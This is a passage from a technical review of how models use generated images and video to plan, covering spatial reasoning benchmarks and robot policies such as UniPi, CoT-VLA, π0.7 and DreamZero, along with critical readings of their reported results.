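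Hypothetical questions therefore seem to be the best candidates, but drawing doesn't always help with them. SAT includes questions about what a camera would see after moving, and still-image generators lowered accuracy on it. *MindJourney* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised accuracy on the real photographs in SAT by using a video model that can follow camera movements. A vision-language model chooses among short camera paths through the scene, the video model generates the views along them, and the vision-language model answers using the most helpful views. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on average across four vision-language models without extra training. OpenAI's o1, for example, went from 74.6% to 84.7%.

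The main difference is probably the generator. Yang and colleagues trained one of their two video models specifically to show what a camera sees as it moves forward or turns, using simulated rooms and real footage. The small set of possible movements also made it harder to request a useless picture. With this video model, all four vision-language models improved by 11 to 27 points on questions about the results of the camera's own actions. Generated views of a still room give little information about how an object moved, and on questions about moving objects, three models' scores barely changed and GPT-4o's dropped from 85.0% to 69.6%.

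Even a suitable generator is unnecessary most of the time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Much to Imagine*, found that on the same photographs a model answered 54% of questions correctly without imagined views, and that the views helped with only 14%. Generating them for every question raised accuracy from 62.0% to 66.6% but took about 30 times as long. Using them only when they led to a right answer would have raised accuracy to 75.3%, an ideal figure because a real system doesn't have that information in advance.

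Training accounts for much of the remaining difference. In VisWorld-Eval, BAGEL practised reading pictures as well as drawing them, and it did not have to invent a plan for using them. After this training, it solved 70.6% of the mazes, whereas an untrained BAGEL solved at most 15% of the easy mazes in VGAU-Diag, even with a correct grid. The mazes differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The gap also reflects training more than drawing, because BAGEL did just as well on mazes after training without images.

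Video models benefit from training too. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a video model trained with automatic checks of its solutions solved 72.2% of mazes, compared with 66.0% for GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro received the mazes as text and had no special training, so the comparison does not show that video is the better medium.

Skills learned this way may not carry over to new problems. He et al. compared the video generator Wan 2.2 with a version fine-tuned on a million synthetic reasoning examples. Fine-tuning raised the score by 40.5 points on tasks with the same structure as the training data, 17.1 on partly similar tasks and 6.2 on dissimilar ones. The successes after training are therefore compatible with the failures without it, because a model can learn to draw usefully for familiar problems while drawing still worsens its answers to unfamiliar ones.

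## Generating the goal first, then the movement: UniPi and CoT-VLA

A model that answers questions has to choose which picture would help, and it often chooses badly, but a robot's training data already contain a useful one. In a recording of a gripper putting a mug on a shelf, the frame two seconds after the current one shows the result the robot should achieve next, so a model can learn to generate that frame without any worked examples. Another model, or another part of the same one, then has to find the movement that produces that result.

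Only the second step, generating the movement, needs recordings with robot commands, and it requires much less knowledge of language or of the range of tasks people might request. However, a wrong picture can lead to a wrong movement, and video generators are poor at showing objects in contact.

### UniPi: a video as the plan

Each robot has its own joints and commands, so experience from one is hard to reuse on another. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, proposed video as a common format for plans. Their system, UniPi, has a planner $\rho$ that generates frames and a separate policy $\pi$ that turns them into actions:

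$$x_{1:H} \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x_0, c), \qquad a_{0:H-1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{0:H}, c)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current camera image and $c$ is the written instruction. Only $\pi$ depends on the robot's joints. In the simulated tests, an instruction such as "put a red block right of a cyan block" goes through five steps:

1. A pretrained language network encodes the instruction.
2. A video diffusion network with 1.7 billion parameters generates ten frames of 48 by 64 pixels, spaced widely in time. It receives a copy of the camera image alongside every frame it denoises, which helps to keep the blocks and bowls where they are.
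3. Another network of the same size fills in the gaps to make 20 frames.
4. A small inverse dynamics model converts the frames into commands. Each command has six joint positions and a signal to hold on to a block.
5. The arm carries out the whole sequence without generating a new plan on the way.

Du and colleagues trained the planner on 200,000 videos of a scripted robot, but needed action labels for only 20,000 of them. They kept 30% of the instructions out of training. In another experiment, they trained on one set of tasks and tested on three others. The table compares UniPi's success rates with the best of four models that predict actions without generating video.

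| Test | Best model without video | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Place a block, familiar instructions | 19.4% | 59.1% |
| Arrange blocks, familiar instructions | 12.8% | 53.2% |
| Place a block, new instructions | 13.2% | 60.1% |
| Arrange blocks, new instructions | 9.6% | 46.1% |
| New task: put a block in a bowl | 14.8% | 51.6% |
| New task: pack an object | 21.7% | 75.5% |
| New task: pack a pair of boxes | 10.5% | 45.7% |

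UniPi did about as well on new instructions for placing a block as on familiar ones, which is good evidence that the planner could recombine what it had learned. The size of its lead is harder to interpret, because the transformer models it beat used a design with about 10 million parameters, against 3.4 billion in UniPi's two video networks. The fairest comparison is with a diffusion model that had a similar network but generated actions instead of frames, and succeeded only 9 to 16% of the time. Even that model had to represent its actions awkwardly, as copies spread across the pixel positions of a network designed for images.

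The planner needs its video to start from the scene in front of the robot. Trained without the first frame, it succeeded on 13.2% of familiar placing instructions, no better than the models without video. Conditioning on the first frame raised this to 52.4%. Filling in the intermediate frames helped most with arranging blocks, where it raised success from 39.4% to 53.2%.

### Where the video plan falls short

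The simulator attaches the nearest block to the gripper when the hold signal is on, so the arm never has to do the most difficult part of the job, which is grasping. UniPi's results therefore provide little evidence about whether generated video is accurate enough to guide real contact.

They also provide little evidence of how much internet video helps a robot to act. To test this, Du and colleagues pretrained the planner on 14 million captioned videos and a much larger collection of captioned images, then fine-tuned it on Bridge, a dataset of real robot demonstrations. A classifier judged from the last frame of each generated video whether the task was complete. Pretraining raised the share of videos judged successful from 72.6% to 77.1%, and the pretrained model could generate videos of some tasks that were absent from the robot footage. But no robot carried out these plans, and a video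 can end with a carrot on a plate even if the grasp it shows would drop the carrot in practice.

An physically impossible frame can make the actions that follow it fail. If the generated video shows a gripper closing beside a mug and then holding it in the next frame, the real arm will make the carrying movements while the mug stays on the table. Zhang and colleagues call this spread of errors the main weakness of designs that generate first and act afterwards. Du and colleagues warn that UniPi may invent objects or movements when the camera can't see the whole scene.

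A robot could limit the effect of an early error by generating a new video after every action, but UniPi could take a minute to produce a highly photorealistic one. At that speed, a robot that replanned at each of 20 steps would spend 20 minutes waiting. An early attempt at a faster version cut the time by a factor of 16, to about four seconds. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) used a compromise in its own implementations of UniPi, in which the robot executes the actions from one video and then generates the next from the frame it has reached. An early error then affects at most one video's worth of movement, provided the robot can recover from where it ended up.

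### CoT-VLA: one picture, then ten commands

The same team's own system, SuSIE, replaces the video with a single goal image, which an image-editing model makes from the current view. A separate policy then tries to reach it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-VLA*, put both steps into one vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. They started from VILA-U, a unified multimodal model that treats images as sequences of tokens. In this report's notation, with $l$ for the instruction, the two steps are

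$$\hat{o}_{t+n} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, l), \qquad \hat{a}_{t:t+m-1} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, l, \hat{o}_{t+n})$$

The goal $\hat{o}_{t+n}$ usually shows the scene a few frames ahead rather than the finished task. If the instruction is to put a mug on a shelf, the first goal might show only the gripper around the handle.

The model takes in the instruction and the camera image, then generates the goal image as a 16 by 16 grid, one position at a time, with four codes at each position. Last, it generates seven action tokens for each of ten commands, and each token stands for one of 256 bins, as in RT-2. The model predicts all 70 action tokens together using full attention, so each can draw on every other and the commands can fit together as one movement. The robot executes the commands, takes a new image and repeats the process.

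Learning to generate the goal image requires only videos and captions. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained that step on robot demonstrations and on two collections of videos of people handling objects, EPIC-KITCHENS and Something-Something V2. They trained the action step on the robot demonstrations alone. The human videos made up only about 7% of the training mixture, so CoT-VLA is a modest test of how much a robot can learn from footage that contains no robot commands.

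During training, the action step receives the true future frame from the recording. When the robot is running, the action step receives a generated frame instead, which may be blurred or wrong in ways that never appeared in the training data.

### How much the picture contributed

LIBERO is a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Three suites test spatial relations, objects and goals respectively, and the fourth has longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues used it to compare CoT-VLA with OpenVLA, an open model that predicts actions directly, and Diffusion Policy, which denoises action chunks and is not pretrained on robot data.

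| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 78.3% | 92.5% | 68.3% | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| OpenVLA | 84.7% | 88.4% | 79.2% | 53.7% | 76.5% |
| CoT-VLA | 87.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% | 69.0% | 83.9% |

The published average for CoT-VLA is 81.1%, which doesn't match its four scores. It came first on both that figure and the average of the four scores, and its lead was largest on the long tasks. In videos of the failures, the other models sometimes carried out the wrong task when two tasks began with similar scenes. CoT-VLA may have done better partly because it had to generate a goal image that fitted the instruction before it moved.

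But CoT-VLA also differs from OpenVLA in its underlying model, its action chunks and its use of full attention. To separate these effects, the team started with a plain VLA built on VILA-U and added one feature at a time, testing each version on the spatial and goal suites. Adding action chunks, then full attention, then goal images improved the results at each step. So the goal images seem to help, but they account for only part of the lead. The test can't show whether the robot benefited from seeing the goal image or whether learning to generate it had improved the network. Later experiments with Fast-WAM address this question.

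The results on real robots are less clear. On a WidowX arm, Zhao and colleagues ran ten trials in each of four categories and gave partial credit for incomplete attempts.

| What changed in the test | SuSIE | OpenVLA | CoT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter around the object | 30% | 75% | 65% |
| Height of the object | 10% | 45% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar instruction | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Which of two objects to move | 40% | 75% | 70% |

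CoT-VLA averages 61% and OpenVLA 59%, a difference of one trial in 40. Zhao and colleagues blame CoT-VLA's lower scores in two categories on failed grasps caused by action chunking, because the robot moves without feedback until a chunk ends. SuSIE generated better-looking goals than CoT-VLA but performed much worse, so visual quality was again a poor guide to usefulness.

The team fine-tuned models on a Franka arm absent from pretraining, using 10 to 150 demonstrations for each of six tasks. CoT-VLA had the highest average, but Diffusion Policy was best on tasks with a single fixed instruction. A goal image adds less there because the robot always has to do the same thing.

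Skipping the pretraining stage reduced CoT-VLA's average success rate on the Franka from 78.8% to 53.7%. Pretraining used both robot demonstrations and human videos, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Robot demonstrations made up 93% of the mixture, so most of the benefit probably came from them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether better goal images would lead to better actions. On two unfamiliar tasks, one of which was moving a scallion to a book with an apple on the cover, they replaced the generated images with frames from a real demonstration. Success rose from 20% to 60% on one task and from 0% to 40% on the other. Each task had only five trials per condition, so the combined increase was from one success in ten to five in ten, which could be due to chance. If the effect is real, poor goal images were a large part of the problem, but the robot still failed half the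 time with real ones.

Generating the goal image made CoT-VLA about seven times slower on average. Predicting ten commands at once spreads that delay over more movement, but the robot gets no feedback while it carries them out, which caused some grasps to fail.

### Goal images as an optional hint: π0.7

The robotics company Physical Intelligence added generated goal images to its π0.7 model in April 2026. Its earlier models π0, π0.5 and π0.6 received only a short written task. π0.7 is the newest model whose design Physical Intelligence has published, although in October 2026 the company began offering customers its "latest robotics models" through a test service.

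π0.7 is a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a prompt that can contain the task, the current subtask, the desired speed and quality, and up to three goal images, one for each of three cameras. The wrist cameras matter because they show how the gripper should meet the object, while the front camera shows where the object should end up.

A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these images. The team started with BAGEL, the unified model that learned to generate images of unfolded paper in the VisWorld-Eval experiments, and trained it further on robot recordings, human video and image-editing data. Given the current views and a subtask such as "open the fridge door", the model generates the views expected once the subtask is done.

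π0.7's training recipe addresses two problems that also affect CoT-VLA. First, a model may come to depend on its goal images. π0.7 learned to predict actions much faster when given the true future frame, because this reduced the task to inverse dynamics. Ai and colleagues therefore included goal images in only 25% of the training examples, so that the model could also work without them. Second, generated images differ from real ones, so the team added training examples with goals from the image model to teach π0.7 to act on imperfect images.

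Generating a set of goal images takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 processors, even after heavy optimisation, while π0.7 needs at most 0.127 seconds on one H100 to produce a chunk of 50 commands. The robot requests new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds, and keeps moving while it waits. The goal images are therefore always slightly out of date. If someone moves the mug during those 1.25 seconds, the new image will show the robot reaching for where the mug used to be.

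Because the images are optional, Ai and colleagues could run the same trained model with and without them. This comparison isolates the effect of the images at run time better than the CoT-VLA ablation does.

| Test | Effect of adding generated goal images |
|---|---|
| Unusual instructions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | Better |
| Moving food from microwave to fridge, after training only on the reverse | Critical for success |
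| Folding towels and shirts on a robot with no laundry data | Significantly better |
| Long new kitchen tasks with step-by-step instructions | Better |
| Short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan | About the same |

The images helped most when the instruction alone was likely to mislead the robot or left the method open. In the microwave task, the training data biased the robot towards the familiar direction, and a picture of the food in the fridge countered that bias. For laundry, the company had data from small, light arms but wanted to use a pair of large industrial ones, which need a different grasp. The pictures hinted at a reasonable grasp for the new robot. With them, π0.7 folded shirts on these arms for the first time and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and were also new to folding with them, succeeded in 80.6% of 30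 attempts.

These gains don't prove that the plan had to be a picture. The images come from a model almost three times the size of π0.7, with its own training on web data, and Ai and colleagues credit that model with a better understanding of the instructions. A language model might have helped as much by replacing "the object I would use to eat soup" with "the spoon". The laundry result is stronger evidence for pictures, since the angle of a gripper on a piece of cloth is hard to put into words.

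### A video, a picture, a path or a sentence

A robot's plan can contain far less than a video. The sizes below are for short plans, with ten points assumed for the path.

| Plan | What it specifies | What it leaves open | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | The route, the order of events and the result | Force, weight and friction | 184,320 pixel values in UniPi's 20 small frames |
| Goal image | The positions of the objects and the arm at one moment | The route and the timing | 1,024 codes in CoT-VLA |
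| Drawn path | Where the gripper or chosen points should go | Grip, rotation and, in a flat image, depth | 20 coordinates |
| Written step | The object and what to do with it | Exact positions and how to grasp | A few words |

A video is the only one of these that shows how the scene should change along the way, which matters if the mug has to go around a vase. But each extra frame takes computation and can introduce errors, and the robot doesn't need most of the pixels. Later systems such as DreamZero generate the video and the actions together, so they don't need a separate step to convert one into the other, but they still have to compute the frames.

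A goal image omits both the route and how long the movement should take. Timing matters because a gripper ten centimetres from a mug should move very differently if the goal is half a second away than if it is five seconds away. PsiBorg, a model described in NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction*, receives a goal frame and first predicts how far away in time it is. Adding this prediction greatly improved the model's predicted actions, compared with using the goal image alone.

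Models that predict motion paths usually follow a set of points on the objects or the gripper, and a controller uses the predicted tracks as a reference. According to Zhang and colleagues, this removes irrelevant background, but someone has to decide which points matter, and the choice may not suit other tasks. For example, two points on a mug's rim are enough to show it sliding across a table, but two points are little help with a towel, which can fold anywhere. Software can also extract a path from a generated video by estimating the pose of the gripper or the objects in each frame. This replaces the learned inverse dynamics model with geometric calculations, but the robot still has to wait for the video to be generated.

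*ACoT-VLA* (2026) plans in the robot's own commands. One part of the model proposes a rough sequence of actions, which guides the part that produces the final ones. *ACoT-VLA* argues that subtasks and goal images are too indirect to convey the detail that precise movement requires. This seems right for a task such as threading a needle. However, ordinary video contains no robot commands, so the planner can't learn from it, which is the main advantage of planning with pictures and paths.

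Written steps are the easiest to produce, and they can work well. When Physical Intelligence prompted π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the task, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained a model on these instructions to generate the steps without a person. But written steps lack geometric detail. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify where to hold the handle, so π0.7 can also take a picture as input.

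Written reasoning can also be useless or harmful, depending on how a model learns it. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) found that forcing reasoning and actions through the same token-by-token decoder lowered performance by 4.2 percentage points. *DeepThinkVLA* also tested models after changing how actions played out in the environment. A model that had learned to imitate written reasoning lost 32.0 points, almost the same as the 31.6 points lost by a model with no reasoning. The remedy was to reward the model for completing tasks, which favoured reasoning that led to successful actions. The goal-image generators in CoT-VLA and π0.7 were not trained this way. They learned to match recorded frames, including details that made no difference to the robot.

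A model can also combine written and visual plans without producing either in full. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) trains one set of internal states to match depth features of the scene and another to carry the content of a written plan, then passes both to the part that generates actions. This keeps some of the geometry missing from a written plan, but it produces no picture that a person could check to stop the robot before it reaches for the wrong mug.

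## A robot model built on a video generator: DreamZero

UniPi and CoT-VLA generate a complete video or goal image before they compute the movement. DreamZero, which NVIDIA released in February 2026, generates frames and commands together in one network with 14 billion parameters. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) call it a world action model (WAM), meaning a robot model that predicts both future observations and the actions that go with them. They preferred "world" to "video" because a later model might predict touch, force or learned features instead of frames. Read broadly, the definition also covers CoT-VLA.

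### Why start from a video generator?

RT-2 could follow the instruction to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift because it had learned from web images to recognise her and from robot data to move a can. Ye and colleagues argue that a VLA like this would fail to untie a shoelace unless its robot data included that skill. A model can learn what a shoelace is from captioned images, but not how a knot loosens when someone pulls the lace. An NVIDIA developer blog post makes the more general claim that a vision-language backbone "learns to describe the world, not predict how it evolves".

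DreamZero starts from Wan2.1, a model that turns a still image into a video and has already learned from footage of things moving. Ye and colleagues reason that the model only has left to learn what a particular robot looks like as it works and which commands produce the movements in the video. They therefore added little to the network, mainly small modules that read the robot's joint positions and convert actions to and from the network's internal format. They joined the views from all the cameras into one picture so that the original network could accept them. But they retrained the main network in full, because training only a small set of added weights gave worse results.

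### Two predictions in one network

Let $c$ be the instruction and $q_t$ the robot's joint positions. DreamZero models the frames and commands of the next chunk jointly, and Ye and colleagues split that joint prediction into two factors:

$$p(o_{t+1:t+H},\, a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_{1:t}, c, q_t) = p(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid o_{1:t}, c, q_t)\; p(a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_{1:t+H}, q_t)$$

The first factor is video prediction and the second is an inverse dynamics model. An exact factorization would keep $c$ in the second factor. Leaving it out assumes that the instruction adds no information about the commands once the frames are known. That assumption is reasonable for moving a mug to a shelf, but less so for "squeeze the sponge gently", because video doesn't record force.

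UniPi used a separate network for each factor. Ye and colleagues trained one network for both because they expected the commands to match the frames more closely. With two networks, the planner can generate a movement that the inverse dynamics model was not trained to convert into commands. This argument is sensible, but they did not test a two-network version of DreamZero, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

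The training method is flow matching, applied to one long list that contains both the compressed frames and the commands. With $s$ for the denoising time, the loss for one chunk is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(s)\,\big\lVert u_\theta([z_s, a_s];\, C, c, q, s) - \big([z_1, a_1] - [z_0, a_0]\big)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_1$ and $a_1$ are the recorded frames and commands, $z_0$ and $a_0$ are noise, $z_s$ and $a_s$ are mixtures of the two, $C$ is the earlier part of the recording, and $w$ weights the noise levels. Although the factorization puts the video first, the network denoises the frames and commands together at the same rate, rather than finishing the video and then inferring the actions from it.

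### One control cycle

On the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms, each chunk lasts 1.6 seconds and contains eight video frames and 48 commands. For example, the instruction might be to put a mug on a shelf.

1. The software joins the camera views into one picture and compresses it. It also encodes the instruction and the joint positions.
2. It draws random noise for the next frames and the next 48 commands.
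3. The network denoises both together. The frames might show the gripper closing around the handle, and the commands should produce that movement.
4. The software smooths the commands, sends them to the arms and discards the predicted frames.
5. The cameras record what really happened, and these real frames go into the network's memory in place of the predicted ones.

The last step keeps prediction errors from building up across chunks. If the gripper misses the handle, DreamZero's next prediction starts from frames that show the miss. But the model's memory covers only the last 6.6 seconds, so it no longer includes frames from a minute ago that show which cupboard the mug went into.

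DreamZero also outputs its actions directly, so it needs no search over candidates.

The model generates chunks in order, basing each on the earlier ones. Ye and colleagues also built a version that processes a fixed-length clip all at once. On easy pick-and-place tasks, both versions completed 50% of the work on average, but the chunk-by-chunk version produced smoother motion and ran three to four times as fast.

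### From 5.7 seconds to 0.15

A simple implementation on one processor took 5.7 seconds to generate each 1.6-second chunk, so the robot would have stood still most of the time. The team first had the arms carry out one chunk while the network computed the next. The network then only had to finish before the current chunk ran out, though a long delay would still have left the robot acting on an old view of the scene. The team aimed for a delay of less than 0.2 seconds and achieved it by combining several changes. The table gives the cumulative speed-up on NVIDIA's GB200 processor.

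| Change | How it saves time | Speed-up so far |
|---|---|---|
| New processor only | Faster hardware | 1.1 times |
| Two processors | Each step needs one pass with the instruction and one without, and these now run side by side | 1.8 times |
| Reused velocities | When the denoising direction hardly changes, the software skips the network and reuses the last velocity | 5.4 times |
| Compiled code | Less time lost between operations | 10.9 times |
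| Better low-level routines | Faster attention and fewer waits | 14.8 times |
| Four-bit numbers | Less precise arithmetic for most of the network | 16.6 times |
| DreamZero-Flash | One denoising step | 38 times |

Reusing velocities cut the number of full network runs from 16 to about four. This works because samples travel along nearly straight paths for part of the way, so re-estimating the direction there would add little.

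The last change required more training. When the team cut the original model from four denoising steps to one without retraining it, its task progress in clearing a table fell from 83% to 52%. The model had learned to denoise actions alongside equally noisy frames, but with one step it must produce finished actions while the frames are still noise. DreamZero-Flash is trained for this situation with noisier frames, which are on average only 12.5% of the way from noise to data instead of halfway. It achieved 74% task progress with one step.

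At 0.15 seconds per chunk, the model runs about seven times a second, or 7 Hz. The arms still receive 30 commands a second, so the robot would carry out only four or five commands from each chunk before a newer chunk replaced the rest. Running at this speed takes two GB200 processors, whereas Ye and colleagues note that current VLAs can run at more than 20 Hz on consumer graphics cards.

When Flash uses a single step, the only future frames the network receives as input are random noise. If it plans the movement visually, the plan exists only in its internal activity, yet it lost just nine points of progress, a difference within the margin of error. This raises the question of whether a robot needs to generate video at all when it runs, which Fast-WAM later tested directly. Ye and colleagues found that producing only the actions would save DreamZero little time, because the number of steps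 and the size of the network account for most of the delay.

### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new places

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. They trained two versions of each VLA. One started from a vision-language model with no robot training, which is the closest match to DreamZero's starting point. The other started from the released VLA, which had already learned from thousands of hours of recordings of many robots. They then trained every version on the same robot data as DreamZero, with the same batch size and number of steps.

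The team trained a separate DreamZero for each robot. The AgiBot's training data was about 500 hours of people controlling the robot remotely. The data for the Franka, a single arm, was DROID, a public dataset of more than 50,000 demonstrations, according to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. The tests took place far from where the training data was collected, so even familiar tasks involved unfamiliar rooms and objects.

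The main score is task progress, which gives partial credit. A robot that picks up a marker but never draws the line scores more than zero.

| Test | Trials per model | VLAs without robot pretraining | Best VLA with robot pretraining | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, ten familiar tasks | 80 | Near 0% | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| AgiBot, ten new tasks | 80 | Below 1% | 16.3% | 39.5% |
| Franka, 20 new tasks | 40 | – | 33% | 49% |

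The team's main claim is that DreamZero makes more than twice as much progress as VLAs on new tasks and in new environments. That holds on the AgiBot, but on the Franka's new tasks DreamZero made only about one and a half times as much progress. It completed nine of its 40 trials there (22.5%), compared with five of 40 (12.5%) for GR00T N1.6 and three of 40 (7.5%) for π0.5. These are too few successes to be sure of a difference.

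A task counts as new on the AgiBot if the training data lacks that combination of motion and type of object. Folding socks would be new to a robot that had only folded shirts. Some of the ten new tasks therefore closely resemble familiar ones, such as stacking cubes after training on stacking bowls. Others, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, differ more. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin (85.7%) and shaking hands (59.2%), and averaged about 31% on the other eight.

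The pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. This earned them partial credit, so their 16.3% score probably overstates how much of the new tasks they could do.

The near-zero scores of the VLAs without robot pretraining are more puzzling. These models could not reliably pick up a piece of fruit after 500 hours of demonstrations, and a 14-billion-parameter version did no better. Ye and colleagues conclude that VLAs struggle to learn from varied data, but an unsuitable training recipe could also explain such low scores on an easy task. Comparing against a baseline near zero also doesn't show how large the advantage of video pretraining is. Outside groups have since compared WAMs and VLAs themselves.

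The team then gave the models many demonstrations of three specific tasks and ran ten trials of each. DreamZero did about as well as the pretrained VLAs at folding shirts, with 33 hours of demonstrations, and at clearing tables, with 40 hours. It was clearly better at packing fruit, with only 12 hours. Three tasks can't establish a trend, but an advantage on the task with the least data is what one would expect if video pretraining mainly makes up for missing robot data. The VLAs' comparable results on the other two tasks also fit poorly with the slogan "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models," which NVIDIA says came out of a talk by Jim Fan, one of DreamZero's project leads.

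### Varied data instead of repeated demonstrations

The DreamZero team sought variety in its demonstrations, whereas developers usually collect many demonstrations of each task under similar conditions. Operators worked in 22 real places, including homes, shops and restaurants. For each recording, they chose three loosely defined tasks, such as tidying a table, from a printed sheet. Once a task had appeared in 50 recordings, it came off the sheet, and the operators had to think of new ones. The average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 smaller steps.

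To test this approach, Ye and colleagues trained another DreamZero on 500 hours of repeated demonstrations of 70 tasks. On easy pick-and-place tasks, it made 33% progress, compared with 50% for the model trained on varied data. The difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. They suggest that the video generator needs little more training to predict frames, so DreamZero mainly has to learn inverse dynamics, which takes examples of many movements in many situations. They did not train a VLA on the repetitive data, so it is hard to say whether varied data suits WAMs in particular or robot models in general.

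### Video without commands and a new robot

DreamZero's loss covers frames as well as commands, so the model can learn from clips without commands by using only the video part of the loss. To test this, the team filmed eight demonstrations by YAM, a different two-armed robot, and eight by people wearing cameras for each of nine of the ten new tasks. The robot clips totaled 20 minutes and the human clips 12. The team then continued training DreamZero on an equal mix of these clips and its original data.

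| Training | Task progress on the AgiBot |
|---|---|
| Original DreamZero | 38.3% ± 7.6 |
| With video of people | 54.3% ± 10.4 |
| With video of YAM | 55.4% ± 9.5 |

These are relative gains of about 42% and 45%. However, the ranges are standard errors, and each gain is less than one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so chance could explain it. The comparison also lacks a model that received the same extra training without the new clips. The clips showed the same tasks as the test, so the experiment tests learning a task by watching it, which is narrower than learning from arbitrary online video. The result would still be valuable if a larger study confirmed it, because 12 minutes of video of someone doing chores is easy to record.

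The team also adapted DreamZero to control YAM itself, using 55 recordings of 11 tasks, about 30 minutes of loosely structured "play". The model could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects that weren't in the recordings, such as pumpkins, teddy bears and paper bags. Ye and colleagues suggest this worked because YAM and the AgiBot look alike on camera, since both have two arms with similar grippers, and because learning which command produces a movement may take less data than learning a whole policy. They report no scores for this experiment and no comparison with a VLA, so it shows that quick adaptation is possible but not how reliable it is.

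### When the robot follows a wrong video

Ye and colleagues say that DreamZero's performance is "fundamentally tied to video generation quality". If so, improvements in video generators would also benefit robotics.

Part of the paper's evidence is that a larger video model worked better. DreamZero made 50% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks with 14 billion parameters and 21% with five billion. The smaller model also more often generated objects or events that were not there, then acted on them. But the experiment changed network size and video quality together, and a larger network may be better at choosing actions for reasons unrelated to its video.

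The rest of the evidence comes from failures, and in most of them the robot did what the generated video showed, but the video was wrong. When the AgiBot was asked to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard, DreamZero generated a video of the left arm passing the marker to the right. The robot then picked up the marker and passed it across without drawing anything. In another trial, the Franka arm had to open an oven before putting bread in, but the video showed it picking up the bread first. The arm did so, reached the oven with its gripper full and got stuck.

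These cases don't prove that the video caused the movement. One network produced both, so a single error inside it could have led to a wrong video and a matching wrong action. A better test would be to change the generated frames and see whether the actions change too, much as Zhao, Lu and colleagues did when they replaced CoT-VLA's generated goal images with real ones.

The marker and the bread moved plausibly in these two failures, but the robot set out to do the wrong thing. A generator that modelled contact and friction perfectly could still plan to pick up the bread before opening the oven. Fixing such errors requires video that follows the instruction better, and the physics benchmarks would not measure that improvement.

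Chen (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, also found that existing WAMs often predict the wrong motion in open-ended settings and then take the wrong action. Chen gives two reasons: general video models are not trained with manipulation in mind, and adding action components carelessly can damage a video model's ability to generalise. The second reason weakens the idea that a robot model simply inherits what the video generator has learned. Chen therefore trained the video model further on captioned clips of manipulation before adding actions. The resulting model has 14 billion parameters, yet its videos followed instructions 11 points more often than those of Cosmos3, which has 64 billion, so video quality does not depend on size alone. It also beat the strongest competing policy by 18.5 points on real tasks with ALOHA, a two-armed robot, without training on those tasks. Better video again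 accompanied better actions, but Chen had also changed the design of the policy, which may explain some of the improvement.

Ye and colleagues expect that, even with good video, DreamZero would struggle with tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as putting a key in a lock, because its training data favours variety over repeated practice.

### What the successors changed

Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics company, trained LingBot-VA 2.0 from scratch instead of fine-tuning a video generator, according to 陈 (2026) in *蚂蚁灵波发布具身原生世界动作模型LingBot-VA 2.0*, which reported its release on 10 July 2026. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* that generators built for making films are a poor foundation for robots. These generators usually let every frame in a clip depend on every other, including later ones, but a robot has only past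 frames to work from. Converting a generator to predict forwards in time relies on scarce robot data and may erase some of what it learned. LingBot-VA 2.0 also trains on web video, but it learns from the start to predict later frames from earlier ones.

The model's way of compressing frames is also different. DreamZero's compression network learned only to reproduce pixels. The Robbyant team trained theirs to match the features of an image-recognition model as well, so that the code carries more of a scene's meaning. They then trained another network to compare the codes of two consecutive frames, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, and summarise the change in a much smaller code $\ell_t$. A further network has to rebuild the second frame from the first with only this summary to go on:

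$$\ell_t = q_\phi(z_t, z_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = K_t z_t + \delta_t$$

It computes both $K_t$ and $\delta_t$ from $\ell_t$. $K_t$ moves content around the picture, and $\delta_t$ adds whatever that movement can't produce. Since $\ell_t$ is too small to hold a copy of the next frame, it has to describe what changed. In a clip of someone pushing a mug, $\ell_t$ should represent something like the push. It can then substitute for the commands missing from web video, although it can also capture camera shake, which is not an action a robot should learn.

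Two other changes in LingBot-VA 2.0 address weaknesses seen in DreamZero. Neighbouring chunks of video look so similar that a model can score well by repeating the previous chunk, so LingBot-VA 2.0 is also trained to predict several chunks ahead. It also uses a vision-language model, the kind of model DreamZero was meant to replace, as a planner. Running about twice a second, the planner divides a long task into steps and determines when each is complete, which might have led the Franka to open the oven first.

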